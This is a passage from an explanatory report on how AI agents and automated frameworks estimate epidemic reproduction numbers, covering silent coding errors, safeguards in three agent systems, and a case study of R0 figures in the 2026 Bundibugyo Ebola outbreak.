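The models got one prompt each time, with no documentation, no tools and no chance to correct their mistakes. The group calls this a deliberately harsh baseline and says the results should count as a lower bound on what models can do. Both models are also old by late-2026 standards. In January 2026 the project's description gave no results and listed the paper as forthcoming, so it doesn't show how often the code was correct. Three runs of each combination are also too few to measure reliability precisely, because a model that writes correct code 70% of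 the time has a 34% chance of getting all three right.

The task using realistic surveillance data would be difficult even for a perfect programmer, because a change in Rt cannot be distinguished from a change in ascertainment from case counts alone. Unless the program includes outside information about testing, or an assumption about how quickly ascertainment can change, its priors will largely determine how much of a change in cases it attributes to each.

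### Errors that leave a plausible number

An agent that can run its own code gets an error message when it calls a function that doesn't exist or combines tables of different sizes. It then changes the code and tries again. This removes the errors that stop the program, so the mistakes left in the finished code are mostly ones that produce no error message.

Treating report dates as infection dates is a typical silent error. Suppose every generation interval is exactly five days, and every infection appears in the records exactly eight days after it happens. A program that divides today's reports by those from five days ago calculates

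reports(t) / reports(t−5) = infections(t−8) / infections(t−13) = R(t−8)

The program reports the correct Rt from eight days ago under today's date. If restrictions cut Rt from 1.4 to 0.8 on 1 March, the program keeps reporting 1.4 until 8 March. During the first days of March, new infections are 43% lower than they would have been without the restrictions, but a minister reading the estimate would conclude that the restrictions had failed.

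The code runs, every count is positive and an Rt of 1.4 is ordinary, so nothing in the output looks wrong. The program may even forecast the next day's reports well, because reports follow the renewal equation as infections do, but with a delay. A test on a simulated epidemic with a constant Rt would not reveal the mistake, since Rt eight days ago would equal Rt today. To detect the mistake, the simulation needs realistic reporting delays and a change in Rt on a known date.

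An agent can also make the opposite mistake. German case data, for example, are organized by date of symptom onset or by date of test. If a file's "date" column contains onset dates and the agent corrects for the whole delay from infection to report, it will place every change in transmission too early. The file may not include enough information to tell which date it uses.

Mistakes in units can be just as hard to see. A mean generation interval of 15 days is 2.1 weeks. If an agent copies 2.1 from a paper that reports the interval in weeks and enters it as days, the value will pass a check that allows any interval known for a human disease, because influenza's serial interval is only slightly longer. If cases double every ten days, the error lowers the estimate of R from 2.6 to about 1.16 (assuming that the standard deviation shrinks in proportion). The estimated share of transmission that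 control measures must prevent falls from 62% to 14%.

| Error | Result | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a missing function | No estimate | The error message |
| A negative generation interval | No estimate, if the software checks its inputs | A general range check |
| Weeks entered as days | R too close to 1 | A range check specific to the disease |
| Report dates used as infection dates | Changes in Rt appear too late | A simulated epidemic with a dated change |
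| An interval from the wrong period or population | R too high or too low | Reading the original study |
| Expanded testing counted as transmission | Rt too high | Knowing that testing changed |

The tasks in the earlier rows of the table are easier to automate than those in the later rows. Three systems try to automate whole epidemic analyses by limiting what an agent can write.

### Whole analyses

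*EpidemIQs* (Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) gives its agents the most freedom. Teams of language-model agents divide a study into five phases: background research, modelling, simulation, analysis and writing the paper. The agents choose the contact network, the stages of the disease and the parameter values. An existing simulator then runs the epidemic, and the agents analyse the output. Software checks that each team has filled in all the required fields, and other agents review intermediate results and check the graphs for anything odd.

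In tests with GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, a study took 20 minutes and cost $1.57 on average. The system completed every workflow, but its average success rate on the tasks was 79%, so it could deliver a finished paper without doing everything asked of it. Human experts gave the work an average of 7.98 out of 10, and a language model also scored it.

Many of the test questions were theoretical. One asked what share of people to vaccinate at random to stop an epidemic with an R0 of 4. The answer is 1 − 1/4, or 75%, which a reviewer can check on paper. An Rt estimate from last week's case reports cannot be checked against a known answer, so a good score on the theoretical questions is only modest evidence that a system can produce such an estimate.

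*Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (Datta, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents EPIAGENT, a system that checks its epidemic model before writing any code. Its agent first draws a diagram of how people move between stages such as susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered. Software rejects diagrams with impossible connections, and a language model checks whether the rest fit the scenario. If the scenario includes waning immunity, for example, recovered people need a way to become susceptible again.

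The agent then fills in a prepared code outline, and a fixed procedure fits the parameters to past data. The agent can't alter that procedure to get a better result. Further checks confirm that no group has a negative number of people and that nobody vanishes from the population. The designers treat a negative value as a sign that the model's structure is wrong, and they chose not to raise it to zero because that would hide the problem.

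These checks rule out impossible epidemics, but a model can pass them and still describe the wrong epidemic. For example, a model can keep the population constant whether its infectious period is five days or ten. EPIAGENT evaluates its models by how well they fit past data and by using language models to check whether the results make sense for each scenario. As with forecasts, a good fit doesn't show that the assumed interval is correct.

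The Epydemix Agent Framework restricts the agent most. *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani, 2026) describes an agent that normally chooses a model from a list and puts the model's settings in a file of about 20 lines, instead of writing simulation code. The software checks the settings against a register of each parameter's units and allowed range, and runs tested code only if they pass. It then saves the results with the settings that produced them. The agent can still write its own code for an analysis that the file can't express, but it then loses these protections.

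| | EpidemIQs | EPIAGENT | Epydemix Agent Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses | Contact network, disease stages, parameters and analysis | Disease stages and the code for the model | Model from a list, and its settings |
| Software fixes | Simulator and output format | Code outline and fitting procedure | Simulation and fitting code |
| Automatic checks | Required fields, and agents' review of results | Structure, population totals, and language-model review | Settings, before each run |
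| Evaluation | Task success, human experts and a language model | Fit to past data and consistency with the scenario | Time, length and cost of sessions |

Gozzi and colleagues ran 50 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5 on five tasks. The agent used the framework in half of the sessions and the underlying library directly in the rest. The framework cut the median cost of one task by 48% but raised that of another by 81%, because it stored 18 separate simulations with their settings. The sessions measured resource use, so they don't show that the framework made the results more accurate. The researchers call for shared benchmarks that measure correctness.

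In one task, the agent simulated an epidemic with a transmission rate of 0.35 a day and a recovery rate of 0.1, which gives an R0 of 3.5 in the simplest model, and then had to estimate these values from the simulated cases. The data covered 120 days and continued well past the peak, which makes the recovery rate easier to estimate. Early in a real outbreak, the main evidence is the growth rate, which here is 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25 a day. A transmission rate of 0.45 and a recovery rate of 0.20 would produce the same growth with an R0 of 2.25, and rates of 0.30 and 0.05 would produce it with an R0 of 6. The task would be a useful start, but a harder version would stop the data before the peak and test whether the agent reported this ambiguity.

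In a separate case study, the researchers asked the agent to compare vaccination strategies for a new respiratory virus in Italy, with an R0 of 2.5 and an infectious period of five days. The textbook transmission rate is 2.5/5 = 0.5 a day, but Epydemix multiplies the rate it is given by the population's contacts, so the right value was 0.5/13.9, or 0.036. Entering 0.5 would have simulated an epidemic with an R0 of about 35. The agent scaled the rate correctly in all four runs with the framework. It also noticed each time that the library's built-in measure of the total share infected doesn't work for the kind of vaccine in the study.

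The agent received written warnings about both traps, one in the prompt about adjusting the transmission rate for contacts and one in the framework's instructions about the built-in measure. The result is encouraging because it shows that an agent can follow written expert advice consistently, but it doesn't show that the agent would have found either trap without the warnings.

The four runs used different vaccination rates because the prompt specified only a "high" rate, without a number. Three runs used 1% to 1.3% of people a day and one used 0.5%. As a result, peak hospital occupancy under rapid vaccination ranged from 1,090 to 45,161 beds. Every run stayed below Italy's assumed limit of 55,000, so all four led to the same conclusion. If the limit had been 40,000, rapid vaccination would have been insufficient in one of the four runs. The software did not reject any of these rates because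 all were valid settings.

### How much review the safeguards can replace

Tested components can greatly reduce the code that people need to check. A reviewer can read a 20-line settings file in minutes, whereas an agent's own estimator may have hundreds of lines that change from run to run. Software can also apply the same rule every time, while reviewers get tired and, as EpiForecasts found, may have no time to look at all. For example, software could block Rt estimates until someone enters a generation interval, which would prevent the error that EpiNow2's one-day default allows. It could also test each new program on simulated epidemics before running it on real data.

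A second language model is a weaker check than it seems if it is prone to the same conceptual errors as the first. Suppose an agent makes a silent error in 10% of analyses, and a checker catches 80% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, 2% of analyses remain wrong. If it can't recognise half of them because it is prone to the same errors, 6% remain wrong. A simulated epidemic with a known Rt is a better check on the code because the correct answer doesn't depend on a language model's output.

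Neither kind of check covers information missing from the data. In the earlier example of expanded testing, an agent could use an error-free program with the right generation interval, pass every test described above, and still report that a shrinking epidemic was growing if it had no information about the change in testing.

Some of this local knowledge is written down, and language models are good at processing text. Exploratory research by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, found that AI can help bring together scattered outbreak information faster than manual review (*AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential*, August 2026). The centre considers human oversight essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance. *The Digital Health Perspectives*, a report by Consoli, Bertolini and colleagues from the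 same centre, lists invented information and slow updating of knowledge among language models' technical limits.

An agent with access to health ministry bulletins could therefore learn that testing had expanded and mark the affected estimates. This weakens the argument that software can never supply local knowledge. But the bulletin may appear after the estimate, or omit how many extra infections the new tests are finding. And if nobody has written down that a clinic closed last week or that a laboratory ran out of supplies, someone has to call and ask.

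For a standard analysis, tested components could replace most of the line-by-line review of code, provided that people have checked those components. They can't replace review of the data and the assumptions. An agent could make that review quicker by giving a reviewer who knows the outbreak a single page that lists the interval it used and its source, what each date column means, and whether it found any recent change in testing.

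### Recommending policy

Some researchers have gone further and let language model agents choose the response. In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave each of several US states its own agent and simulated the COVID-19 epidemic from April to December 2020. The agents exchanged information and decided how to spread travel between states over the coming weeks, but they could not reduce the total. If 80,000 people were due to travel from one state to another over eight weeks, an agent could admit 5,000 in the first week and 15,000 in the fourth, but all 80,000 had to arrive by the end.

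In an experiment with five states, the agents' policy led to 25.7% fewer infections and 34.0% fewer deaths than actually occurred. It also did better than random changes to travel and than a set of rules the researchers based on expert practice. Mississippi and Texas, where real restrictions had been looser, improved most. The agents lowered Rt and made it steadier, but it stayed above 1.

That last result makes the reductions harder to interpret. When Rt is above 1, delaying an infected traveller delays a chain of infections without ending it, and the simulation counts only what happens by 31 December. Suppose infections grow by 2% a day and a policy postpones the whole epidemic by three weeks. The total on any given date is 34% lower, even though transmission is just as fast. Postponing infections doesn't by itself prevent them, but it is valuable if a vaccine or more hospital beds will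 arrive in the meantime.

The results for individual states raise a similar doubt. In Arizona, infections fell by about 10% and deaths by 29.3%. Changing when people travel doesn't make the disease less deadly, so it doesn't explain the larger fall in deaths. Deaths occur weeks after infection, so some may have been delayed until after the simulation ended, or the simulator may not have matched Arizona's real deaths well. An error in the simulator looks like an effect of the policy wherever simulated outcomes are compared with recorded ones.

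The simulation also made the agents' job easier than a government's. The prompt gave them the goal of limiting the spread, and the fixed travel total represented the downsides of restrictions. A real government would have to weigh those downsides, obtain the legal power to limit travel between states and persuade people to comply. The agents received each state's infection and death figures directly from the simulator, whereas officials in 2020 relied on reports that lagged infections by a week or more and missed many of them.

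## Case report: reproduction numbers in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak

Bundibugyo virus is one of several viruses that cause Ebola disease. It had caused two known outbreaks before 2026. *The First 100 Days of Five Ebola Outbreaks* reports 131 cases in Uganda in 2007 and 62 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in 2012. In the third outbreak, the earliest known patient fell ill on 24 April 2026 (Akem and Oben, *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, 2026). The DRC declared the outbreak on 15 May, the day after laboratory tests pointed to an Ebola virus other than the Zaire species. The DRC had 2,073 confirmed cases by mid-July and 5,514 by 22 August. Uganda confirmed 20 cases and ended its outbreak in August, and Kenya and Nigeria later reported cases too. By 2 December the DRC had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in 69 health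 zones, and transmission was still active in 44 of them, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

Modellers, journalists and private analysts all published reproduction numbers for this outbreak. The best known, an R0 of 2.51 that CDC used in June, began as an assumption.

### The model behind CDC's projections

Three weeks after the declaration, *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026) projected how large the outbreak might be by 22 August. Its model is a branching process, which builds an epidemic one infected person at a time. Each simulation starts with one person who catches the virus from an animal. The software randomly draws how many people that person infects and the date of each infection, then does the same for everyone newly infected.

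The supplement *Model parameters and assumptions for branching process model of Ebola disease outbreak* lists the settings. The mean number of infections scheduled per person varies between simulations, with a median of 2.87. R0 is lower because the model cancels any infection scheduled after a patient has recovered. About two-thirds of patients survive, and roughly 19% of their scheduled infections fall after recovery. This removes 0.67 × 0.19, or 13%, of all scheduled infections, leaving an R0 of about 2.5 (87% of 2.87). CDC's modellers based this setting on two studies of earlier Ebola outbreaks and noted that published values of R0 vary widely.

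The modellers then calibrated the model by keeping only simulations that resembled the real outbreak. A simulation had to reach an assumed number of deaths by 24 May, with the first death no later than 24 April. They kept 500 simulations for each assumed number of deaths.

Calibration hardly changed R0. The settings imply that the middle half of R0 values ran from about 2.3 to 2.7 before calibration, and it ran from 2.27 to 2.82 afterwards, with a median of 2.51. R0 changed little because nobody knew when the outbreak began. A slowly spreading virus that started early and a fast one that started late can both cause 50 deaths by 24 May. Requiring a death by 24 April excludes some very fast outbreaks, but a slow one can still meet this requirement by starting earlier. The typical simulation began around 19 February with 50 assumed deaths, 8 February with 100, and 29 January with 200. Each doubling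 of deaths moved the start ten or eleven days earlier, which is about how long cases take to double in this model.

The modellers tried death tolls of 50, 100 and 200 because the true total was uncertain. By 24 May, the DRC had reported 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected ones. The modellers then simulated four levels of isolation, starting that day. In these simulations, isolated patients entered care an average of two days after their symptoms began and infected nobody once in care.

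The table gives the results for 50 deaths. The last two columns give approximate values of Rt, one using CDC's R0 and the other using the lower value of 1.37 from an earlier outbreak. Both rely on the model's timing assumptions, under which isolation prevents nearly 90% of a patient's transmission.

| Patients isolated | Chance of at least 20,000 cases by 22 August | Rt if R0 is 2.51 | Rt if R0 is 1.37 |
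|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 17% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 1% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 0% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

To stop the outbreak growing, health workers need to isolate about two-thirds of patients if R0 is 2.51, but fewer than a third if it is 1.37.

The estimated risk also depended on the assumed number of deaths. With 70% of patients isolated, the chance of at least 10,000 cases was 6% if 50 people had died by 24 May and 42% if 200 had. Mooring and colleagues attribute the risk of a very large outbreak mainly to how large the outbreak already was when it was discovered. They add that their analysis gave no evidence of an unusually large R0, but it could hardly have provided such evidence because R0 was an input.

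### The European appraisal

Twelve days later, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) reviewed the available models in *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026). ECDC described 2.51 as relatively high and warned that the projections may therefore be too large. For comparison, it cited an estimate of 1.37 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 2.02) from a previous outbreak of the same virus in the same area, apparently the one in 2012.

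ECDC's other comparison was EpiForecasts' estimate for the current outbreak, which put R0 between 1.29 and 3.06 (90% credible interval). EpiForecasts had fitted a model to suspected and confirmed cases and deaths in the DRC and to cases that had reached Uganda. To stop growth, health workers would need to isolate about a quarter of patients at the lower end of that range and about three-quarters at the upper end. The same model estimated that between 2,321 and 8,011 people had been infected by 13 June, when laboratories had confirmed 782 cases.

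A later study supports ECDC's view that 2.51 is high for this virus. *Estimated Transmissibility and Case Fatality Rate of Bundibugyo Virus, Uganda, 2007* (de Padua and Akhmetzhanov, 2026) reanalysed 110 cases from the first outbreak and estimated a reproduction number of 1.55 (1.02 to 2.36) before control measures. However, the 2026 outbreak spread through an area with mining, displacement and armed conflict, and it may have grown so large partly because transmission there was unusually easy.

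The early growth rate is also compatible with CDC's assumption. *Early epidemiological and spatial assessment of the Bundibugyo virus outbreak 2026* (Ebengo, Akilimali and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the outbreak initially doubled about every ten days. That gives an R of roughly 2.2 to 2.6 if the mean generation interval is 12 to 15 days, although expanding surveillance can make early growth look faster than it is. An R0 of 2.51 was therefore a defensible assumption, but the data available in June were not enough to distinguish it from 1.5.

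ECDC similarly says that, across all the models it reviewed, many combinations of settings fitted the data, and analysts' prior expectations may have influenced which ones they chose.

### How an assumption became an estimate

In September, *What Outbreak Metrics Can and Cannot Tell Us* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Infection Control Today, reported that CDC's model had "estimated R0 for this outbreak at approximately 2.51, inside the expected range". CDC's modellers had taken the value from earlier Ebola outbreaks, so it was bound to fall inside that range.

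The article is otherwise careful about uncertainty, and it is easy to copy the figure of 2.51 without the warning that comes with it. Mooring and colleagues give the figure in a footnote, just after a sentence saying that the calibrated values were "nearly identical to the input assumption".

Other writers changed the projections slightly when they repeated them. Africanews (2026) reported that isolating 20% of cases could mean more than 20,000 infections and roughly 4,000 deaths. In CDC's report, the highest category was more than 4,000 deaths, and 69% of simulations with 20% isolation fell in that category. On 10 July, *Ebola could top 10,000 cases by late August without stronger response* (Omollo, 2026) described the five-week-old scenarios as new projections. De Padua and Akhmetzhanov cite CDC for a projection of more than 2,000 cases within three months, but 2,000 was one of CDC's thresholds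 for deaths, and its thresholds for cases were 10,000 and 20,000.

An automated literature tool could repeat any of these errors. For example, a tool collecting R0 values for Bundibugyo virus might record 2.51, with a range of 2.27 to 2.82, for the DRC in 2026. Every field would match the source, but the record would still be misleading unless it had a field for whether the value was estimated or assumed. AgentSLR had similar trouble separating new findings from cited ones.

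The error could grow when the tool combines studies. CDC's range covers the middle half of its simulations. If the tool processed it as a 95% interval, 2.51 would appear to be by far the most precise value available. Weighted by apparent precision, the average of the assumed 2.51 and the two real estimates, 1.37 and 1.55, would be 2.2, with 72% of the weight on the assumed value. The two real estimates alone give 1.4. A planner using the tool's average would conclude that health workers must isolate about 60% of patients instead of about 35%.

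If someone then used 2.2 as the prior for a new model with equally weak data, the new estimate would also be close to 2.2 and would look like independent confirmation. A reviewer could prevent this in a minute by reading the footnote, and so could an AI agent instructed to trace every parameter to its source data.

### The projections and the August count

By the end of the projection period on 22 August, the DRC had recorded 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), from the European Society of Clinical Microbiology and Infectious Diseases (ESCMID). The case count was in CDC's lowest category, below 10,000, and far below the 20,000 that had made headlines. This does not by itself show that the estimate of 2.51 was too high.

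That conclusion requires comparable counts, but CDC's model projected all infections, including those that surveillance misses. In August, Yap Boum of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) said experts believed that only 30–40% of cases were being detected, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak may be three times the official size*. If so, 5,514 confirmed cases imply about 14,000 to 18,000 in total, above CDC's 10,000 mark.

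The deaths also suggest that many cases were not counted. CDC assumed, based on the two earlier outbreaks, that about a third of infected people would die, but 48% of confirmed patients had died. Either the disease was deadlier or surveillance was missing many survivors. If a third of infected people died and every death was recorded, 2,642 deaths imply about 8,000 infections, not counting people who were still ill. Deaths were in CDC's middle category, 2,000 to 3,999, even though confirmed cases were in the lowest.

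Estimating R0 from infection counts, even perfect ones, requires knowing how many patients were isolated. In CDC's model, an outbreak with an R0 of 2.51 and half of patients isolated has an Rt of about 1.4. An outbreak with an R0 of 1.37 and no isolation has almost the same Rt, so the two would grow at nearly the same pace.

No source gives the share of patients isolated, but other figures suggest it was well below the 70% scenario. Infection Control Today, citing Africa CDC, reports that 63% of the 719 deaths in the last two weeks of August occurred in the community, which WHO defines as outside dedicated treatment centres. Only 15–20% of new patients were already on a list of known contacts. Patients who died in ordinary clinics may have been partly isolated, so these figures cannot be matched directly to one of CDC's scenarios.

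People also change their behaviour when a deadly disease arrives, and may avoid visiting the sick or touching the dead. CDC's model left out these changes, which would reduce the number of cases even if R0 had been 2.51 at the start. The August count therefore rules out the most extreme simulations but is compatible with a wide range of R0 values.

Projections that avoided reproduction numbers had the opposite problem. In *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to cumulative confirmed cases up to 14 July. Their scenarios for 14 January 2027 ranged from 2,435 to 10,839 cases. The outbreak passed the lowest projection within weeks and the highest by 17 November, when WHO counted 11,613 cases.

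The lower scenarios came from curves that level off, but the data gave little information about where. When the researchers removed a restriction on the shape of one curve, it fitted the past data more closely and levelled off above 24,000 cases. The highest scenario continued the recent average of 47.6 new cases a day. Mwenebitu and colleagues had warned that their projections were highly uncertain and that their preferred curve had predicted too few cases in all four of their tests.

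### Notebooks on two weeks of data

EpiEstim is free and the DRC's daily counts were online, so anyone could estimate Rt within days of the declaration. At least two people published web notebooks with their code and results in late May or soon after, apparently without outside review. Neither notebook indicates whether its author used AI.

The notebook *Epidemic Curve and Rt estimation of the 2026 Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak* uses 131 confirmed cases reported from 14 to 27 May. With a mean serial interval of 12 days, EpiEstim estimated Rt at 39.7 for the first week and 2.91 for the last. The notebook describes the sharp fall as a possible effect of the response.

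The Cori formula gives a different explanation for the fall in the estimate from 39.7 to 2.91. It divides the cases in a window, plus the prior's shape of 1, by the total infectiousness, which here includes a small contribution from the prior. The first window contains 81 cases, so the total infectiousness was only 82/39.7, or 2.1. The last window contains 71 cases, so the total was 72/2.91, or 24.7. Between the two windows, cases fell by 12% while total infectiousness increased twelvefold.

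This is an extreme case of the Cori method's bias at the start of a data series, since most of the people who infected the first confirmed patients had caught the virus before 14 May. As the days passed, patients from the first week entered the calculation as possible sources of infection, and the estimate fell. It would have fallen the same way with exactly ten cases every day. Confirmed cases in the notebook's data changed little, from 60 in the first seven days to 71 in the next seven.

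Cori and colleagues advise waiting one mean serial interval before estimating, which would have excluded most of the notebook's estimates. EpiEstim still calculated them, and their credible intervals did not reflect the problem. For example, the estimate of 39.7 had an interval of about 32 to 49.

The other notebook, *Ebola DRC & Uganda 2026* (2026), estimates an R0 of 5.45 and a latest Rt of 3.92. Its 18 daily counts add up to 904, the number of suspected cases at the time. The official series had gaps, which the author filled by interpolation. For the weeks before the declaration, the estimated growth rate of 0.168 a day largely reflects that interpolation. That rate implies that cases doubled every four days, compared with about every ten days in the study by Ebengo and colleagues.

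The notebook also has two coding or reporting errors. Its text gives the formula R0 = 1 + r × mean interval, which yields 3.0 with the notebook's own figures, but its code uses the more suitable gamma formula, which yields 5.45. The more serious error affects Rt. The early counts are three days apart, but the code passes them to EpiEstim as if they were from consecutive days. The program ran normally and produced a smooth graph, even though this error shortened the interval between 24 April and 24 May from 30 days to 17.

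| Source | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Epidemic Curve and Rt estimation* | Confirmed cases, 14 to 27 May | Rt of 39.7, falling to 2.91 |
| *Ebola DRC & Uganda 2026* | Suspected cases, partly interpolated, to 24 May | R0 of 5.45, latest Rt of 3.92 |
| Mooring and colleagues | Assumed from earlier outbreaks | R0 of 2.51 |
| EpiForecasts | Several data sources, to 13 June | R0 of 1.29 to 3.06 |
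| Infection Control Today | Confirmed cases, mid-June to mid-July | Rt of 1.25 to 1.32 |
| Infection Control Today | Confirmed cases, last week of August | Rt of 0.92 |

### What testing capacity does to Rt

Laboratory staff, supplies and samples limit how many cases can be confirmed. *2026 Bundibugyo virus outbreak* (Houldcroft, 2026) reports that the DRC had 8 confirmed and 246 suspected cases by 18 May. Many clinics could test only for the Zaire species, so the daily number of confirmed cases in the first weeks depended heavily on how many samples reached a suitable laboratory.

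Suppose infections double every ten days, but the only laboratory can confirm 12 cases a day. Confirmed cases stay at 12 a day, and after a few weeks EpiEstim gives an Rt of 1 even though infections are still doubling. Because the estimate follows laboratory capacity rather than transmission, it jumps towards 2 when a second laboratory opens and confirmations rise to 24 a day, then falls back to 1 once the past counts used in the calculation are also 24 a day.

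Testing remained a problem after the first weeks. An Infection Control Today article also used the Cori method, with a longer window of 14 days and a serial interval from the Zaire species. Its Rt estimates averaged 1.68 in the second half of July, when daily cases climbed to a peak of 127. WHO attributed part of the increase in reported cases to more testing and cleared backlogs, though it said transmission was also rising. The article makes the same point and warns that Rt cannot separate these reporting effects from rising transmission.

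The estimate of 0.92 for late August has the same weakness. At that time, health workers were collecting and testing samples from 72% of suspected cases. If that share had risen to 90% within one serial interval, with no change in transmission, the estimate would have been 0.92 × 90/72, or 1.15.

### The September dispute over control

On 11 September the Congolese government announced that the outbreak was "under control" and had peaked at the start of the third week of August. Xinhua's *DR Congo says Ebola outbreak "under control" despite persistent risks* (2026) reported that the government cited falling indicators, slower transmission in parts of Ituri province, and ten health zones with no new cases for at least 21 days. WHO had described the outbreak that week as "uncontrolled and increasingly heterogeneous".

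WHO supported its view with provincial case counts. Over three weeks, confirmed cases fell by about 6% nationally and 25% in Ituri, but rose by more than 76% in neighbouring North Kivu, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains "uncontrolled" as transmission trends diverge* (2026). These percentages, and North Kivu's share of about a third of new cases, imply that out of every 100 earlier cases, about 78 were in Ituri and 18 in North Kivu. Three weeks later, the corresponding numbers were about 58 and 32, with a national total of 94. If both trends had continued for another three weeks, the total would have risen to 104, which a single national Rt below 1 would not have shown.

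Africa CDC also disagreed with the government. Its director-general, Jean Kaseya, said on 17 September that the data were not sufficient to confirm a peak (Xinhua, *Peak of DR Congo Ebola outbreak not yet confirmed*, 2026). He wanted to see a sustained decline shown by complete local data, reliable contact tracing, rapid detection of cases and community deaths, and no further geographic spread. Only about 27% of the contacts who should have been under observation were listed, and North Kivu had 316 patients for 220 beds. On the same day, an Africa CDC expert group supported "cautious optimism" but said the outbreak remained a continental emergency (allAfrica, *Ebola Response Shows Progress, but Outbreak Remains a Continental Emergency*, 2026).

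None of these reported statements cites an estimate of Rt. Officials argued publicly about case counts, provinces, contacts and beds. Infection Control Today had published its Rt values four days before the government's announcement, but no evidence connects the two. Officials may have seen other estimates in private.

An Rt estimate would probably not have settled the argument. The official totals give an average of 82 new confirmed cases a day between 26 August and 10 September, 67 between 15 September and 17 November, and 62 from then until 2 December. With a generation interval of 15 days, that decline corresponds to an average Rt of about 0.95 if detection did not change, so the government may have been right that the peak had passed. But few people would call the outbreak controlled when cases would take about seven months to halve at that rate and the DRC confirmed another 5,528 between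 10 September and 2 December.

### Decisions the models informed

The clearest documented use of a model is ECDC's assessment of the risk to Europe, which does not depend on a published value of R. ECDC combined an estimate of how many people were infected in the affected provinces with air travel data, and calculated that about one in 26,000 travellers would be infected (90% uncertainty interval one in 14,000 to one in 63,000). It rated the risk of an imported case as very low. France later detected one imported case, which is compatible with a low risk but shows why hospitals still had to prepare.

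Imperial College London's *Imperial researchers estimate scale of Ebola outbreak in DRC* (2026) describes work with WHO and regional authorities in the first days to estimate the outbreak's size. By 20 May the researchers thought 400 to 900 people might have been infected. One of their two methods worked backwards from suspected deaths, using the fatality rate and the delay from symptoms to death in earlier outbreaks, along with an assumption about growth (Imperial College London, 2026). The result gave officials a reason to search for undetected cases, but the published accounts do not identify a decision that it changed.

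Flowminder's *Population movements from Bunia, Mongbwalu and Rwampara* (2026) used mobile-phone data to rank health zones by how many people travelled there from the places where the outbreak began. By 1 June, eight of the ten highest-ranked zones had confirmed cases, including some that had none when Flowminder first published the list. A surveillance team could use such a ranking to decide where to look for cases without knowing R, though it is not documented whether any team did.

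CDC presented its projections at a press briefing on 5 June, recorded in CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). Mooring and colleagues argued that the response might need resources on the scale of the 2014–2016 epidemic in West Africa. CDC said that the projections did not change its assessment that the risk to the US population was low. Also on 5 June, WHO and Africa CDC launched a response plan seeking US$518 million, as WHO reported. The published projections are unlikely to have determined that sum, because a plan of this size takes longer than a day to prepare, although the people preparing it could have seen earlier drafts of the projections. WHO had already declared an international emergency in May.

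If the R0 estimate had been 1.4 instead of 2.5, CDC would still have recommended finding cases, tracing contacts, isolating patients and burying the dead safely, because an outbreak grows at either value. The estimate matters more for deciding how many beds, tracers and burial teams to pay for. A range from 1.3 to 3.1 would have shown the uncertainty better than the single figure of 2.51, and planners could have prepared for the upper end while researchers collected data to narrow the range.
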